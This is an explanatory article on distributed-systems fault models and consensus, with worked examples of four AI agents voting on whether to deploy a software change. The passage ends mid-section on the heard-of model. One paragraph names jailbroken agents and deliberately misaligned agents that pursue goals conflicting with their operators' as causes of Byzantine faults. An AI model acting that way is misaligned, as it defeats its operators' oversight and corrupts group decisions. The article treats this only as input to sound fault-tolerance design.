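# Crash, omission, timing and Byzantine faults: the hierarchy of fault models and where AI agents fall in it

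## What a fault model is

A distributed system is a group of computers or programs that do a job together by sending one another messages, such as a bank of file servers, an air traffic control system or a team of AI agents. A member will eventually fail, so the system's designer has to decide beforehand what a faulty member might do. A fault model records that decision by listing what faulty members can do and limiting how many members can be faulty. The narrowest models let a faulty member do nothing worse than stop. The widest, the Byzantine model, allows any behaviour, including sending false messages coordinated with other faulty members.

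### Processes, messages and rounds

The literature calls each member of the system a *process*, which may be a processor, a server or an AI agent. Each process has a local state and follows a *protocol*, a set of rules that determines what the process does next, based on that state and the messages received so far. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes a formal model in which messages wait in a buffer until the recipient collects them. In each step of this model, a process either collects messages or sends one message to one other process. A process that must send the same message to three others therefore needs three steps, and it can fail after sending the message to only one or two of them.

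Many protocols divide time into *rounds*. In each round every process sends its messages, receives messages that others sent it in the same round, and then updates its state.

Suppose four AI agents, A, B, C and D, maintain a piece of software and must decide whether to deploy a change. Each agent tests the change independently and chooses a vote, "deploy" or "hold". In the first round, it sends its vote to the other three. In the second, it passes on the votes it received. Each agent then has three reports of every other agent's vote, one first-hand and two second-hand. It counts a missing report as "hold" and accepts the vote that at least two of the three reports agree on. Finally, it follows the majority of the four votes, treating a tie as "hold".

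An agent that follows this protocol from start to finish is a *correct process*, and any other is faulty. The letter n stands for the number of processes, four here, and f for the largest number of them that the designer assumes to be faulty. (Many papers write t or k for f.)

Suppose A is the faulty one. It could crash, stopping for good after it sends its vote to B but before it sends anything to C or D. It could omit a message, continuing to work but failing to send its vote to C. It could be late, with the right vote reaching the others after they have closed the first round. It could give a wrong value, reporting "deploy" to all three others although its tests called for "hold". Or it could equivocate, sending "deploy" to B and "hold" to C and D.

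### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which everyday speech and some research treat as near-synonyms. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

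Suppose a stray particle strikes A's memory and flips a bit. The strike is the fault. The stored vote, which now reads "deploy" instead of "hold", is the error. A fails when it sends that vote. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

The failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. When A sends the wrong vote, the group of four has a fault, and whether the group also fails depends on its protocol. A fault model describes how a component fails, as its neighbours observe it, and is called a "fault" model because that failure is a fault in the whole system. Some authors write "failure model" and mean the same thing.

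### Which faults, and how many

Calling a system fault-tolerant is not a definite claim unless we specify which faults it tolerates. In *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, Gärtner treats naming the class of faults as the first prerequisite of the design and uses a toy program to show why. The program has one variable, x, which it switches back and forth between 1 and 2. A fault may set x to 0 at any moment. To tolerate this fault, the program needs only one extra rule, which sets x to 1 whenever it is 0. Once the fault stops recurring, the program returns to its normal cycle. But if some other event set x to 3, none of the rules would apply, and the program would stay stuck permanently.

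Gärtner's formal definition generalises the example by treating a fault as an extra, unwanted transition added to those a program can normally make from one state to the next. To model a crash, he gives the process an additional variable, "up", which is initially true. The fault sets it to false, and every ordinary action of the process requires it to be true, so the process does nothing more. A fault class is a set of such transitions, and a program described as "tolerant" is always tolerant of a particular set.

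The number of faulty processes matters as much as the type of fault, and Dwork and colleagues include both in their definition of a correct protocol. The designer fixes a type of fault and a number f. The protocol is f-resilient if it meets its conditions in every run in which at least n − f of the n processes are correct and the others deviate only in ways the fault type allows. The definition doesn't involve probability, so the protocol has to work even if an adversary chooses which f processes fail and when. The definition guarantees nothing about other runs. If the designer assumed f = 1 and two of the four agents are faulty, the group may deploy a broken change even though the proof of the protocol is sound.

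In practice, then, the guarantee is worth no more than the chance that the assumption about f holds. Keidar and Marzullo, in *The Need for Realistic Failure Models in Protocol Design*, observe that most published algorithms adopt "at most f out of n" without any justification. They trace the approach to SIFT, a fault-tolerant aircraft control computer of the 1970s, and they spell out what the limit silently assumes:

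- all types of fault are equally likely;
- the chance that a process fails does not depend on how long the protocol runs;
- every process has the same chance of failing;
- processes fail independently of one another.

The last assumption is often false, and they cite the Code Red worm, which could infect every Microsoft web server. They also describe protocols that detect f failures and then carry on as though no more could occur. But f failures are some evidence that the estimate of f was too low, so a sensible designer would allow for more.

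### Consensus

Theorists usually compare fault models on one task, *consensus*, in which each process starts with an input value and the processes have to settle on a common output. The task is less special than it sounds. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, a survey of 1993, find it underneath clock synchronisation, reliable communication and the reconfiguration of a system after a fault. A consensus protocol has to meet three conditions:

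- **Agreement:** no two correct processes decide differently.
- **Validity:** the decision is one that the inputs permit. In the version that Dwork and colleagues mostly use, if all processes start with the same value, that value is the only permissible decision.
- **Termination:** every correct process eventually decides.

Dropping any one of these requirements makes the problem trivial. Four agents that always answer "hold", whatever their tests found, agree and terminate. Agents that each act on their own test result respect the inputs and finish promptly, but they disagree when their results differ. Agents that never decide never contradict one another or the inputs.

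All three conditions apply only to correct processes, because no protocol can control what a faulty process decides. A weaker form of validity applies only in runs where no process is faulty.

Consensus does not guarantee a good decision. If all four agents run the same inadequate test and vote "deploy", they will deploy the bad change even if the protocol works flawlessly. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault, because the system met its specification but the specification did not capture what its users needed.

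### How long to wait

The agents' protocol is still incomplete, because B has to know when the first round is over, and that depends on how long a message can take. There are three standard assumptions about this delay.

A *synchronous* system has known upper bounds on how long a message takes and on how much faster one process can run than another. If A's vote has not arrived within the time these bounds allow, B can conclude that something is wrong with A. An *asynchronous* system has neither bound, so B cannot tell whether a silent A has crashed or is merely slow. Dwork and colleagues recall from earlier work that no deterministic consensus protocol of the kind they study can withstand even a single crash in an asynchronous system.

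A *partially synchronous* system lies between a synchronous and an asynchronous one. Dwork and colleagues introduced two versions. In the first, a bound on message delay exists but is unknown. In the second, the bound is known but holds only from some unknown moment onward, the global stabilisation time, before which messages may arrive late or not at all. They present the differences as a game between the protocol's designer and an adversary, with a different order of moves in each case. In a synchronous system, the adversary chooses the bound and the designer then writes a protocol to suit it. If the bound is unknown, the designer writes the protocol first and the adversary then chooses the bound. If the bound holds only eventually, the adversary chooses the bound, the designer writes the protocol, and the adversary then chooses the moment from which the bound applies.

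If a designer guesses a bound on delay and treats anything slower as a fault, a guess that is too low may soon make every process count as faulty. A guarantee that covers only correct processes would then cover none. For this reason, Dwork and colleagues do not count a message lost or delayed before stabilisation as a fault by its sender. Whether a late vote from A is a fault therefore depends on the assumption about delay. It is a fault in a synchronous system but normal in an asynchronous one.

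### Masking a fault and finding the culprit

Once a fault has happened, the system can either outvote it or track it down. The two-round exchange of the four agents does the former. It follows an example that Barborak and colleagues take from the early work on Byzantine faults. Suppose that A equivocates, telling B and C "deploy" and D "hold", and that the other three are correct. After the second round they hold these reports of A's vote:

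| Agent | From A directly | Relayed by B | Relayed by C | Relayed by D | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | deploy | – | deploy | hold | deploy |
| C | deploy | deploy | – | hold | deploy |
| D | hold | deploy | deploy | – | deploy |

All three accept the same vote for A, so they reach the same decision. The service stays correct without anyone having to identify the faulty process, which is called *masking*. B cannot identify the faulty process from these reports, because it has the same three entries whether A sent D something different or D misreported what A sent.

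The alternative is *detection*, or diagnosis, in which processes test one another and the system stops relying on those that fail. This is difficult because a faulty tester can report a wrong result. Barborak and colleagues give an example with a ring of five processors, and the same reasoning works for a ring of four agents in which A tests B, B tests C, C tests D and D tests A. Suppose that at most one agent is faulty and that a correct agent always judges its neighbour accurately. D reports that A failed, and C reports that D passed. If D were faulty, C would be correct and would have reported that D failed. So D is correct, and A is faulty.

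Masking has several processes do the same job, so throughput is always lower. Diagnosis lets each process do separate work as long as tests find no faults, but a wrong result may be released before a test identifies the process that produced it, and the verdict is already out of date when it arrives. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can also conceal a gradual loss of redundancy that ends in collapse. If A is permanently faulty and the other processes keep outvoting it, the group appears healthy even though it has already reached its limit of f = 1 faulty processes. Practical systems therefore tend to combine masking with some form of detection.

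### Behaviour, not motive

A fault model describes how a component can behave, whatever the cause. Avižienis and colleagues therefore classify faults and failures separately. They sort faults by origin, for instance natural or human-made, malicious or not. They sort failures by how they appear from outside, based on whether the content or the timing was wrong and whether all users observed the same thing. Suppose a cosmic ray causes A to send "deploy" to B and "hold" to C, and on another day a saboteur inside A sends the same messages. A fault model treats the two incidents as the same fault because B, C and D receive the same inputs, so their protocol copes with either both incidents or neither.

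Byzantine faults can be accidental as well as malicious. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro (2001) counts software bugs and operator mistakes as Byzantine faults, along with malicious attacks. In the university lecture slides *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Michael justifies the model by citing failing hardware and cosmic rays that flip bits at random.

Causes matter when the designer chooses the fault model. A cosmic ray hits one machine at an arbitrary moment, while a saboteur can wait for the worst moment and may have got into two machines. What the designer knows about causes therefore affects which behaviours to allow for and how large f should be. After that, the proof that the protocol works doesn't depend on causes.

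AI agents add some causes of faults. A *jammed* agent works as before, but interference blocks or disrupts its communications. A *buggy* agent has a defect in its trained model or the surrounding software that makes it act wrongly without anyone intending it. A *jailbroken* agent has received input that someone crafted to make it drop its developers' restrictions. A *deliberately misaligned* agent departs from its instructions to pursue goals that conflict with those of its operators. All four labels describe causes. To choose a fault model for one of them, a designer has to ask what A could then send to B, C and D, and how many of the four agents the same cause could affect at once.

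## Crash and fail-stop faults

A process has a *crash fault* if it follows its protocol correctly up to some moment and then stops for good, without announcing that it has stopped. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, state that a crashed process does not recover.

Crash faults would be easy to deal with if a process could only stop between rounds, but it can also stop halfway through a broadcast. Aspnes's *Synchronous agreement* includes this case in its definition. In the round of the crash, some or all of the process's messages fail to arrive, and in later rounds none arrive.

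### Flooding

The standard algorithm for consensus in a synchronous system with crash faults is *flooding*, which Aspnes credits to Dolev and Strong. Each process keeps a set of inputs, each labelled with the process it came from, and starts with only its own. In every round it sends the whole set to everyone and adds whatever it receives. After the last round it uses a fixed rule to pick one input from the set. Which rule it uses doesn't matter much, as long as every process uses the same one.

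Suppose the four agents agree that a single "hold" vote blocks the deployment. A votes "hold" and the other three vote "deploy". A sends its vote to B, then crashes before sending anything to C or D.

| Agent | Votes it has after round 1 | Decision if it stopped there | Votes it has after round 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A hold; B, C, D deploy | hold | A hold; B, C, D deploy | hold |
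| C | B, C, D deploy | deploy | A hold; B, C, D deploy | hold |
| D | B, C, D deploy | deploy | A hold; B, C, D deploy | hold |

If they decided after one round, B would hold the change back while C and D deployed it. In the second round, B forwards A's vote to C and D, so all three have the same set of votes.

Counting a missing vote as "hold" would fix this case in one round, but only by luck. If A votes "deploy" and reaches only B, then B has four votes to deploy, while C and D each have three and an assumed "hold", so B again disagrees with C and D.

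With f = 1, a crash in the second round cannot leave the surviving agents with different sets of votes. If A crashed in round 1, the fault limit rules out another crash. If nobody crashed in round 1, every agent already has all four votes, so a crash in round 2 can only lose duplicates.

With f = 2 the agents need a third round. A could crash in round 1 after reaching only B, and B could crash in round 2 after relaying A's vote only to C, which would leave C and D with different sets. In general, flooding needs f + 1 rounds. At most f processes crash, so at least one of those rounds has no crash. In that round every process still running sends its set to every other, so they all end up with the same set. Later messages add nothing new, so the processes don't need to detect which round had no crash.

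Flooding depends on honest relaying. C and D would disagree if B could withhold A's vote until the last round and then send it only to C, but a crash fault does not allow this.

### Why fewer rounds cannot suffice

Flooding is a crude algorithm, but no protocol can guarantee finishing sooner. Aspnes proves that if f processes may crash and there are at least f + 2 processes, every consensus protocol needs f + 1 rounds in some run.

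The argument is easiest to follow for the four agents with f = 1. Suppose that some protocol always decides after one round. Start from a run in which everyone votes "deploy" and nobody crashes, so that the group must deploy. Then alter the run in small steps:

1. Let A crash just before it sends its message to D. B and C receive exactly what they received before, so they still decide "deploy", and D has to agree with them.
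2. Remove A's message to C, and then its message to B. Each time, at least one correct agent sees no difference, decides as before and ties the others to the same decision.
3. A now sends nothing at all, so nobody can notice if its vote changes to "hold". Change it.
4. Restore A's messages one at a time. The decision stays the same for the same reason.

In the resulting run, no agent crashes, A votes "hold" and the group deploys. Repeating the procedure for B, C and D gives a run in which all four agents vote "hold" and the group still deploys, which violates validity.

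A second round breaks this argument, because D can report that A's message never came. To conceal the difference, D would have to crash too, and f = 1 doesn't allow that. Concealing it for each further round takes another crash, so the bound grows with f. The bound also requires at least f + 2 processes. With only f + 1, flooding for f rounds is enough. If at most f − 1 processes crash, f rounds can handle the crashes. If f crash, only one process survives, so no two surviving processes can disagree.

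All this concerns the worst run. Some protocols stop earlier when few processes actually crash.

### Fail-stop processors

Flooding brings the survivors to agreement, but it doesn't finish the work that A was doing. To take that over, another agent has to know that A has stopped and how far it had got. A *fail-stop* processor supplies both pieces of information. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a method for designing fault-tolerant systems on this idea. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), defines such a processor by three properties:

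- **Halt on failure:** it halts instead of making an erroneous change of state that other processors could see.
- **Failure status:** any other processor can detect that it has failed and therefore halted.
- **Stable storage:** part of its storage survives every failure, and any processor can always read that part. The rest is volatile, and a failure destroys its contents.

If A is a fail-stop processor and halts while testing a change, B can detect the halt, read from A's stable storage which tests A had completed, and run the rest. An application that needs N processors can then survive f failures with N + f of them. Stable storage is likely to be slow and expensive, so a program should write to it rarely, but it must still save enough there for another processor to continue from those records alone.

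Papers use the term "fail-stop" inconsistently. Dwork and colleagues list it as the mildest of their four fault types, in which a processor executes correctly but can stop at any time and cannot restart. This is a crash, with no guarantee of detection or stable storage. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer use the term in the same way in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*. The difference matters because an asynchronous system has no deterministic consensus protocol if processes can crash undetected, but has one if every process can reliably detect every crash. A claim that something is impossible "with one fail-stop fault" therefore needs checking against its author's definition.

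### Building one from ordinary processors

Schneider writes that real processors have none of the three properties, and most are not even good approximations. A perfect fail-stop processor is impossible to build with finite hardware, because a finite number of failures could disable every mechanism for detecting errors. He therefore builds a *k-fail-stop processor*, a group of ordinary processors that behaves like one fail-stop processor unless more than k of them fail.

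The group consists of k + 1 program processors, which all run the same program, and 2k + 1 storage processors, which each keep a copy of the stable storage. When the program writes to stable storage, each program processor sends the write request to all the storage processors. A storage processor carries out the write only if it has received identical requests from all k + 1 program processors. Otherwise it sets a "failed" variable to true, makes no further changes and sends the program processors a "halt" message. A correct program processor halts when it has received this message from k + 1 storage processors. Outsiders read the storage, including the "failed" variable, by accepting a value that at least k + 1 storage processors return.

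The two parts differ in size because the program processors only have to detect errors, while the storage must mask its faults. If at most k of the k + 1 program processors are faulty, at least one is correct, so a wrong value can never be unanimous. That is enough to detect an error and halt, but not to tell which processor was right. The storage has to keep working after the halt, so a majority of its copies must be correct.

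Schneider's paper gives the total as 3k + 1, but k + 1 and 2k + 1 add up to 3k + 2. A fail-stop processor that tolerates one failure therefore needs five ordinary processors. Because programs rarely write to stable storage, several groups can share the same storage processors. Four working units and one spare would need 25 processors if each had its own storage, but only 13 if all five shared three storage processors.

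The construction also requires all correct storage processors to receive the same requests from each program processor, and this requirement gives Schneider's paper its title. Suppose k = 1, with program processors P and Q and storage processors X, Y and Z, and only Q is faulty. On the first write, Q sends the same request as P to X and Y but a different one to Z. X and Y store the new value, while Z keeps the old one and sets "failed". One "halt" message is not enough to stop P. On the second write to the same variable, Q sends the matching request to X and a different one to Y. Now Y sets "failed" too, and P halts. Although all three storage processors are correct, X holds the second value, Y the first and Z the original, so B, which is supposed to take over, finds no value that two copies agree on.

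To prevent this, the storage processors must agree on what Q requested before any of them acts, even though Q sent them different requests. Each write request from a program processor must therefore go through a *Byzantine agreement* protocol, and the program processors' clocks must be synchronised. The builder of a fail-stop processor thus handles Byzantine faults inside the group so that designers of the larger system don't have to.

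Schneider calls his construction "quite expensive", but it assumes nothing about how components fail. Cheaper approximations, such as machines with built-in checking hardware, rely on data about how components usually fail.

### Silent or slow

In Schneider's construction, other processors learn that a processor has halted by reading a variable. Most systems have no such variable, so B has to infer from A's silence that A has crashed. Whether B can do this safely depends on what it knows about delays.

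Freiling, Guerraoui and Kuznetsov, in *The Failure Detector Abstraction*, work out how long B must wait in a synchronous system. They measure time in steps of the processes. Let Δ be the largest number of steps that a sender can take before its message arrives. Let δ be the speed bound: while one process takes δ steps, every other takes at least one. And let s be the number of steps that A needs to receive a question and send a reply. B's question takes at most Δ of B's steps to arrive. A's work on it takes at most s·δ of B's steps. The reply takes at most Δ of A's steps, which is at most δ·Δ of B's. B can therefore set its time-out to

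ρ = Δ + s·δ + δ·Δ

With Δ = 10, δ = 2 and s = 3, the time-out is 36 steps. If B has received nothing from A by then, A has crashed.

Without known bounds, no value of ρ is safe. Freiling and colleagues cite measurements showing that Internet round-trip times vary widely, with a long tail of very slow ones. A longer time-out makes false alarms less likely but can't rule them out, and it makes everyone wait longer after a real crash. Schneider adds that time-outs require synchronised clocks. Otherwise B may conclude that A has halted while C concludes that it hasn't, which could be disastrous if A is still running.

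As already mentioned, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). Some of their assumptions make consensus easier. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. A process can send to all the others in a single step, so it cannot stop halfway through a broadcast. The protocol only needs at least one process to decide eventually. But the processes have no clock, no bound on delay and no way to detect a crash.

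The paper calls a state of the system *bivalent* if both decisions are still possible from it. The proof first shows that at least one starting state is bivalent. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, there would be two with opposite outcomes that differed only in the input of one process, p. But if p crashes at once, nothing distinguishes the two states for the other processes, so they must reach the same decision in both.

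Second, an adversary that controls the order of events can always deliver the next message due and still leave the system bivalent, perhaps after letting other events happen first. If it could not, the outcome would at some point depend on which of two events came first. If the events occur at different processes, their order doesn't affect the resulting state, so both must occur at one process, p. The other processes must be able to decide without hearing from p, since it may have crashed. But whichever way they decide, p may have handled the events in the order that leads to the opposite decision.

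The adversary can postpone the decision forever by repeating the second step. No process crashes in the resulting infinite run, and every message arrives, but the protocol still never reaches a decision because it has to allow for a crash.

Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later, even though nobody knows in advance which ones are dead. They say their theorem does not rule out solutions in practice. Because of the theorem, a designer has to assume something about timing or require less, such as termination with probability 1 instead of certainty.

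Dolev and colleagues studied which timing assumptions matter and found that, here too, it matters whether a process can crash halfway through a broadcast. Suppose message delay has a bound but processes may run at any speed, and a process can receive and send in a single step. If that step can include a message to every other process, some protocol tolerates any number of crashes. If a process can send to only one other process per step, a protocol can tolerate one crash but not two. The intuition is similar to the one for the bound on rounds, in that a message A sent only to B stays hidden only if both A and B crash.

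### Failure detectors

Chandra and Toueg took a different way around the impossibility result. They kept the asynchronous model and added a *failure detector*, a module at each process that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector can wrongly add a healthy process to its list and remove it later, and the lists at two processes can differ.

What makes such an unreliable device useful is a pair of guarantees. *Completeness* concerns crashes that the detector misses, and *accuracy* concerns false suspicions. In the weakest class that Chandra and Toueg consider, both guarantees are modest:

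- **Completeness:** after some time, at least one correct process permanently suspects every process that has crashed.
- **Accuracy:** after some time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

The detector may wrongly suspect all the other correct processes forever, but these two guarantees are still enough to solve consensus as long as a majority of the processes are correct.

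In a typical implementation, processes regularly send each other "I am alive" messages. If B hears nothing from A within its time-out, it adds A to its list of suspected processes. If a message from A then arrives, B takes A off the list and lengthens the time-out for A. In a partially synchronous system, the time-out eventually becomes long enough and the false alarms stop. In a fully asynchronous system they may never stop, and no other implementation could do better, because that would contradict the theorem of Fischer and colleagues. A failure detector still depends on assumptions about timing, but it puts them all in one module, so the designer can prove the rest of the protocol correct without mentioning time-outs.

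The division also limits the damage when the timing assumptions are false. With the protocols of Chandra and Toueg, a detector that misbehaves continuously can prevent the processes from deciding, but it can never make them reach different decisions. The four agents might never decide on the change, but B would not deploy it while C held it back.

None of this produces a fail-stop processor, whose halt others can detect without error. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, point out that the fail-stop model cannot be implemented in an asynchronous system. The Isis system came close by crashing any process that it wrongly suspected of having crashed. Its detector therefore appeared to applications to make no mistakes, but Isis killed some healthy processes.

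### A process that restarts

Real machines and programs often restart after a crash. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) conjectured that most faults in production software are transient, so that resetting the program and retrying will usually work. In the fault model, however, a crash is permanent by definition, so a process that stops, restarts and rejoins the protocol does not fit the definition.

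When a process B crashes and later restarts, the kind of fault other processes see depends on which of its records survive. Suppose B kept all of them in stable storage, including every vote it sent. It then continues from where it stopped. It may have missed messages that arrived while it was down, and it may have failed to send some of its own, but nothing it sends contradicts what it sent before. To the other processes, B looks like a process that kept working but lost some messages, which is how Dwork and colleagues define an omission fault. If the network kept the messages for B until it returned, B only looks slow, which an asynchronous system allows.

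Now suppose that B keeps its records in volatile storage and belongs to a group of only three agents, A, B and C. Any agent may act on a decision once two of the three, itself included, have voted for it. A and B vote "deploy", and A deploys the change. B then crashes and restarts with no record of having voted. It tests the change again, gets a different result and votes "hold", as C does. C now has two votes for "hold" and acts on them. Any two majorities of a group of three share at least one member, and the rule is safe only if that member never votes both ways. B voted both ways even though its program has no bug and nobody tampered with it.

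No crash model permits this behaviour, because a crashed process sends nothing further. An omission model doesn't permit it either, because omission faults only lose messages, and B sent two that conflict. To A and C, B has equivocated. A proof that the protocol tolerates one crash therefore doesn't cover this run, even though the only thing that went wrong was that one machine restarted.

There are two ways to keep such a process within a milder model. B can write each vote to stable storage before sending it, so that a restart can never erase a vote that others have seen, but this adds a slow write for every vote. Or B can stay out of the current run after losing its memory, in which case it counts as crashed. Schneider's scheme for reusing processors takes the second approach. A fail-stop processor that halts stays halted, but the ordinary processors that ran its program undergo diagnostic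 tests, and those that pass return to a pool from which the system builds new fail-stop processors.

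## Omission and timing faults

A process with an *omission fault* follows its protocol correctly but loses some of the messages that it should send or receive. It may lose one message in a million or almost all of them, and it keeps running throughout. Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Freiling (2006), in *Using Failure Detection and Consensus in the General Omission Failure Model*, credit Hadzilacos with introducing such faults and Perry and Toueg with generalising them. In *Distributed agreement in the presence of processor and communication faults* (1986), Perry and Toueg model processes that may fail by not sending or not receiving a message that the protocol requires. The literature now distinguishes three models:

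- **Send omission:** a process carries out the instruction to send a message, but the message never enters the channel.
- **Receive omission:** a message arrives over the channel, but the process's algorithm never gets it.
- **General omission:** a faulty process may do either or both.

In all three models, a faulty process may also crash. According to Delporte-Gallet and colleagues, the usual physical cause of an omission is an overflowing buffer in the operating system.

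An adversary can also cause omission faults. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues study *fair exchange*, in which people who distrust each other want to swap digital items without anyone losing an item and getting nothing back. Each person's computer contains a tamper-proof device, such as a smart card, and the cards run the exchange. The owner of a card cannot change its program or forge its messages. But every message passes through the owner's computer, which can drop it, and the owner can also destroy the card. A cheating owner can therefore cause only omission faults or crashes among the cards, so the protocol doesn't have to tolerate anything worse. Someone who jams an agent's radio link has similarly limited power.

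### A faulty process that keeps working

A crashed process does no further harm, but a process with an omission fault keeps acting on whatever information it has. Suppose B tells the other three agents that it has withdrawn yesterday's change, and A misses the message. A follows its protocol at every step, but it tests the next change against the old version of the software and sends everyone an accurate report on a version no longer in use.

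A also cannot detect that it has missed a message unless the protocol specifies that one should arrive. In Dwork and colleagues' definition of a receive omission, the system removes a set S of messages from the process's buffer, but the process changes its state as though it had received only some subset of S. Its state afterwards is the same as if nobody had sent the missing messages.

Omission faults also break the flooding algorithm, which works for crashes because a process that falls silent stays silent. Suppose again that one "hold" vote blocks the deployment, that f = 1 and that the agents exchange votes for two rounds. A votes "hold", and B, C and D vote "deploy". All of A's messages are lost in round 1, and in round 2 only its message to B arrives. B now has A's vote but no round left to pass it on, so B holds the change back while C and D deploy it. B, C and D are all correct, so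 the algorithm has violated agreement.

A small change repairs it. Each process sends its own vote only in round 1 and forwards each other vote only once, in the round after first receiving it. If A's vote first reaches B in round 2, it must have come through C or D, which received it in round 1. Since A is the only faulty process, the one that forwarded the vote is correct and sent it to everybody. In general, a vote that first reaches a process in round f + 1 has passed through f + 1 different processes, at least one of which is correct and has sent it to all the others.

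### When neither half can hear the other

The repaired algorithm brings the correct agents to the same decision, but it guarantees nothing about A. If A loses incoming messages, it may still deploy a change that the others are holding back. A process can also decide differently from the others and then crash, but one with an omission fault can keep acting on its decision indefinitely. Designers therefore often require *uniform agreement*, which forbids any two processes, correct or faulty, from deciding differently.

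Uniform agreement is impossible if half of the processes can have general omission faults. Take the four agents with f = 2, and suppose that messages pass between A and B and between C and D, but none cross from one pair to the other. A and B vote "hold", while C and D vote "deploy". Two explanations fit:

- C and D are faulty, and lose everything they send to A and B and everything A and B send to them.
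- A and B are faulty, and lose everything they send to C and D and everything C and D send to them.

Under the first explanation, A and B are correct, so they must eventually decide. As far as they can tell, C and D may also have voted "hold", in which case validity would permit only "hold", so A and B decide "hold". Under the second explanation, C and D are correct, and they decide "deploy" by the same reasoning. No agent can tell from what it receives which explanation is true, so both pairs decide in either case, and they decide differently.

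The same argument works whenever n ≤ 2f, because the processes then split into two groups of at most f each. Uniform agreement under general omission therefore requires n > 2f. The argument depends on one pair losing messages in both directions. If faulty processes could only fail to send, or could only fail to receive, the silence between the pairs would mean that all four agents were faulty, which f = 2 rules out.

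With n > 2f, a process in a synchronous system can sometimes discover its own fault. In every round, a correct process receives messages from at least n − f processes, counting itself. A process that hears from fewer must be faulty and can refrain from deciding. Any two groups of n − f processes share a member, so the two halves can no longer both decide. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues show that a correct majority is also sufficient in an asynchronous system if it has a suitable failure detector.

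Dwork and colleagues state that a synchronous system can tolerate any number of omission faults. This is consistent with the bound because their conditions for consensus apply only to correct processes. In the example above, only one pair is correct under either explanation, and its two members agree with each other. Readers therefore can't tell much from a theorem about omission faults without checking whether its agreement condition covers faulty processes.

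### Routing around lost messages

A process that loses only some of its messages can often recover their contents. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues describe two techniques:

- **Piggybacking:** every message also carries the information from earlier ones. If one of A's messages to B gets through, B learns what the lost ones contained.
- **Relaying:** a process sends each message to everyone, and everyone forwards it to the intended recipient. If A never hears B directly but does hear C, then B's messages reach A through C.

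Relaying turns one message into 2n − 1 messages, or seven in the group of four. If every process that hasn't crashed can still send messages to and receive messages from some correct process, the two techniques together mask all omissions, and the designer has to handle only crashes.

A process that permanently loses contact in one direction is the hard case. Suppose the other processes receive A's messages, but A receives none of theirs. A might keep sending instructions based on outdated information about who leads the group. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues handle this case with a failure detector that reports the current leader to each process. Eventually, every correct process gets the same leader's name. Any process whose messages can reach correct processes eventually gets either that name or a blank, meaning it has no valid leader. The leader may be faulty, as long as it can still send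 to and receive from correct processes, because a requirement that it never lose a message could be impossible to meet.

### Who lost the message?

If B never receives A's vote, A may have failed to send it, B may have failed to receive it, or the link between them may have dropped it. The classical models assign the loss to one of these components in advance. Charron-Bost and Schiper object to this practice for several reasons in *The Heard-Of Model*.

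A few lost messages can make every agent in a system count as faulty. Suppose four agents try to send 12,000 messages over 1,000 rounds, and each agent fails to send one. Under the send-omission model, all four agents are faulty. A protocol proved correct for at most one faulty agent (f = 1) therefore has no guarantee for this run, even though 11,996 messages arrived.

Another objection is that a process labeled "faulty" no longer has to meet the protocol's requirements. If A is labeled faulty because of a single lost message, it never has to decide, even if it works perfectly from then on. The choice of A may also be arbitrary, because often nobody knows where the message was lost.

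The classical taxonomy also handles recovery badly. Hutle and Schiper, in *Communication Predicates*, compare two consensus algorithms that use failure detectors, one for processes that crash permanently and one for processes that crash and return with their stable storage intact. They expected the two to be similar, but the algorithm for recovering processes is much more complicated. They attribute the gap to a distinction missing from the usual list of faults, between permanent and transient ones. They therefore classify faults by how long they last and by which processes they can affect:

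| | Permanent | Transient |
|---|---|---|
| **Only a fixed subset of processes** | crash without recovery | omission, or crash with recovery, if some processes never suffer it |
| **Any process** | crash without recovery that could affect every process | omission, or crash with recovery, that could affect every process |

Failure detectors suit the top left cell but cause problems in the others. A typical algorithm makes B wait until it either receives A's message or suspects that A has crashed. If A is healthy and the network drops the message, neither happens and B waits forever, so the algorithm needs reliable links. Hutle and Schiper add that it makes no sense to hold the sender, the receiver or the link responsible for a transient fault, since the next message may well get through.

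Charron-Bost and Schiper instead describe only which messages arrive. In their *heard-of model*, HO(p, r) is the set of processes from which process p receives a message in round r. A message that misses its round is lost. Assumptions about the system are conditions on these sets, such as "in every round, every process hears of at least n − f processes" or "in every round, any two processes hear of at least one process in common". When the four agents split into halves, A and B hear only of {A, B}, while C and D hear only of {C, D}. The two sets share no member, so the second condition fails. This description does not require deciding which half was faulty.

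An example algorithm from Hutle and Schiper shows the benefit of this. In each round, every process sends its current vote to all. A process that receives votes from more than two thirds of the group, including itself, updates its vote, and the others keep theirs. If all but at most n/3 (rounded down) of the votes an updating process received are the same, it adopts that vote. Otherwise it adopts the smallest value it received under some fixed ordering. If it received more than 2n/3 identical votes, it also decides on that value.

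In a group of four, a process must therefore hear of at least three agents to update its vote, may ignore one dissenting vote, and needs three identical votes to decide. Suppose A votes "hold", the others vote "deploy", and each agent loses one outgoing message in round 1:

| Agent | Hears of | Votes received | Vote after round 1 | Decision in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | hold, deploy, deploy | deploy | none |
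| B | B, C, D | deploy, deploy, deploy | deploy | deploy |
| C | A, C, D | hold, deploy, deploy | deploy | none |
| D | A, B, D | hold, deploy, deploy | deploy | none |

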